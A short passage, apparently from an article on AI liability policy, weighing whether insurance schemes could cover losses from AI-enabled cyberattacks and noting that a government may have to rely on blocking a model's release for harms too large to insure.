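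An AI scheme of this kind could compensate people after a serious cyberattack, but it couldn't cover a trillion-dollar loss. An insurer with a $16 billion limit also has no financial reason to care how far the damage exceeds it. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Cyberattacks are among the risks that insurance could most plausibly cover, because insurers already sell policies against hacking and can estimate what a break-in costs. For harms that no company or insurer could pay for, a government would have to rely on its power to stop a model's release.
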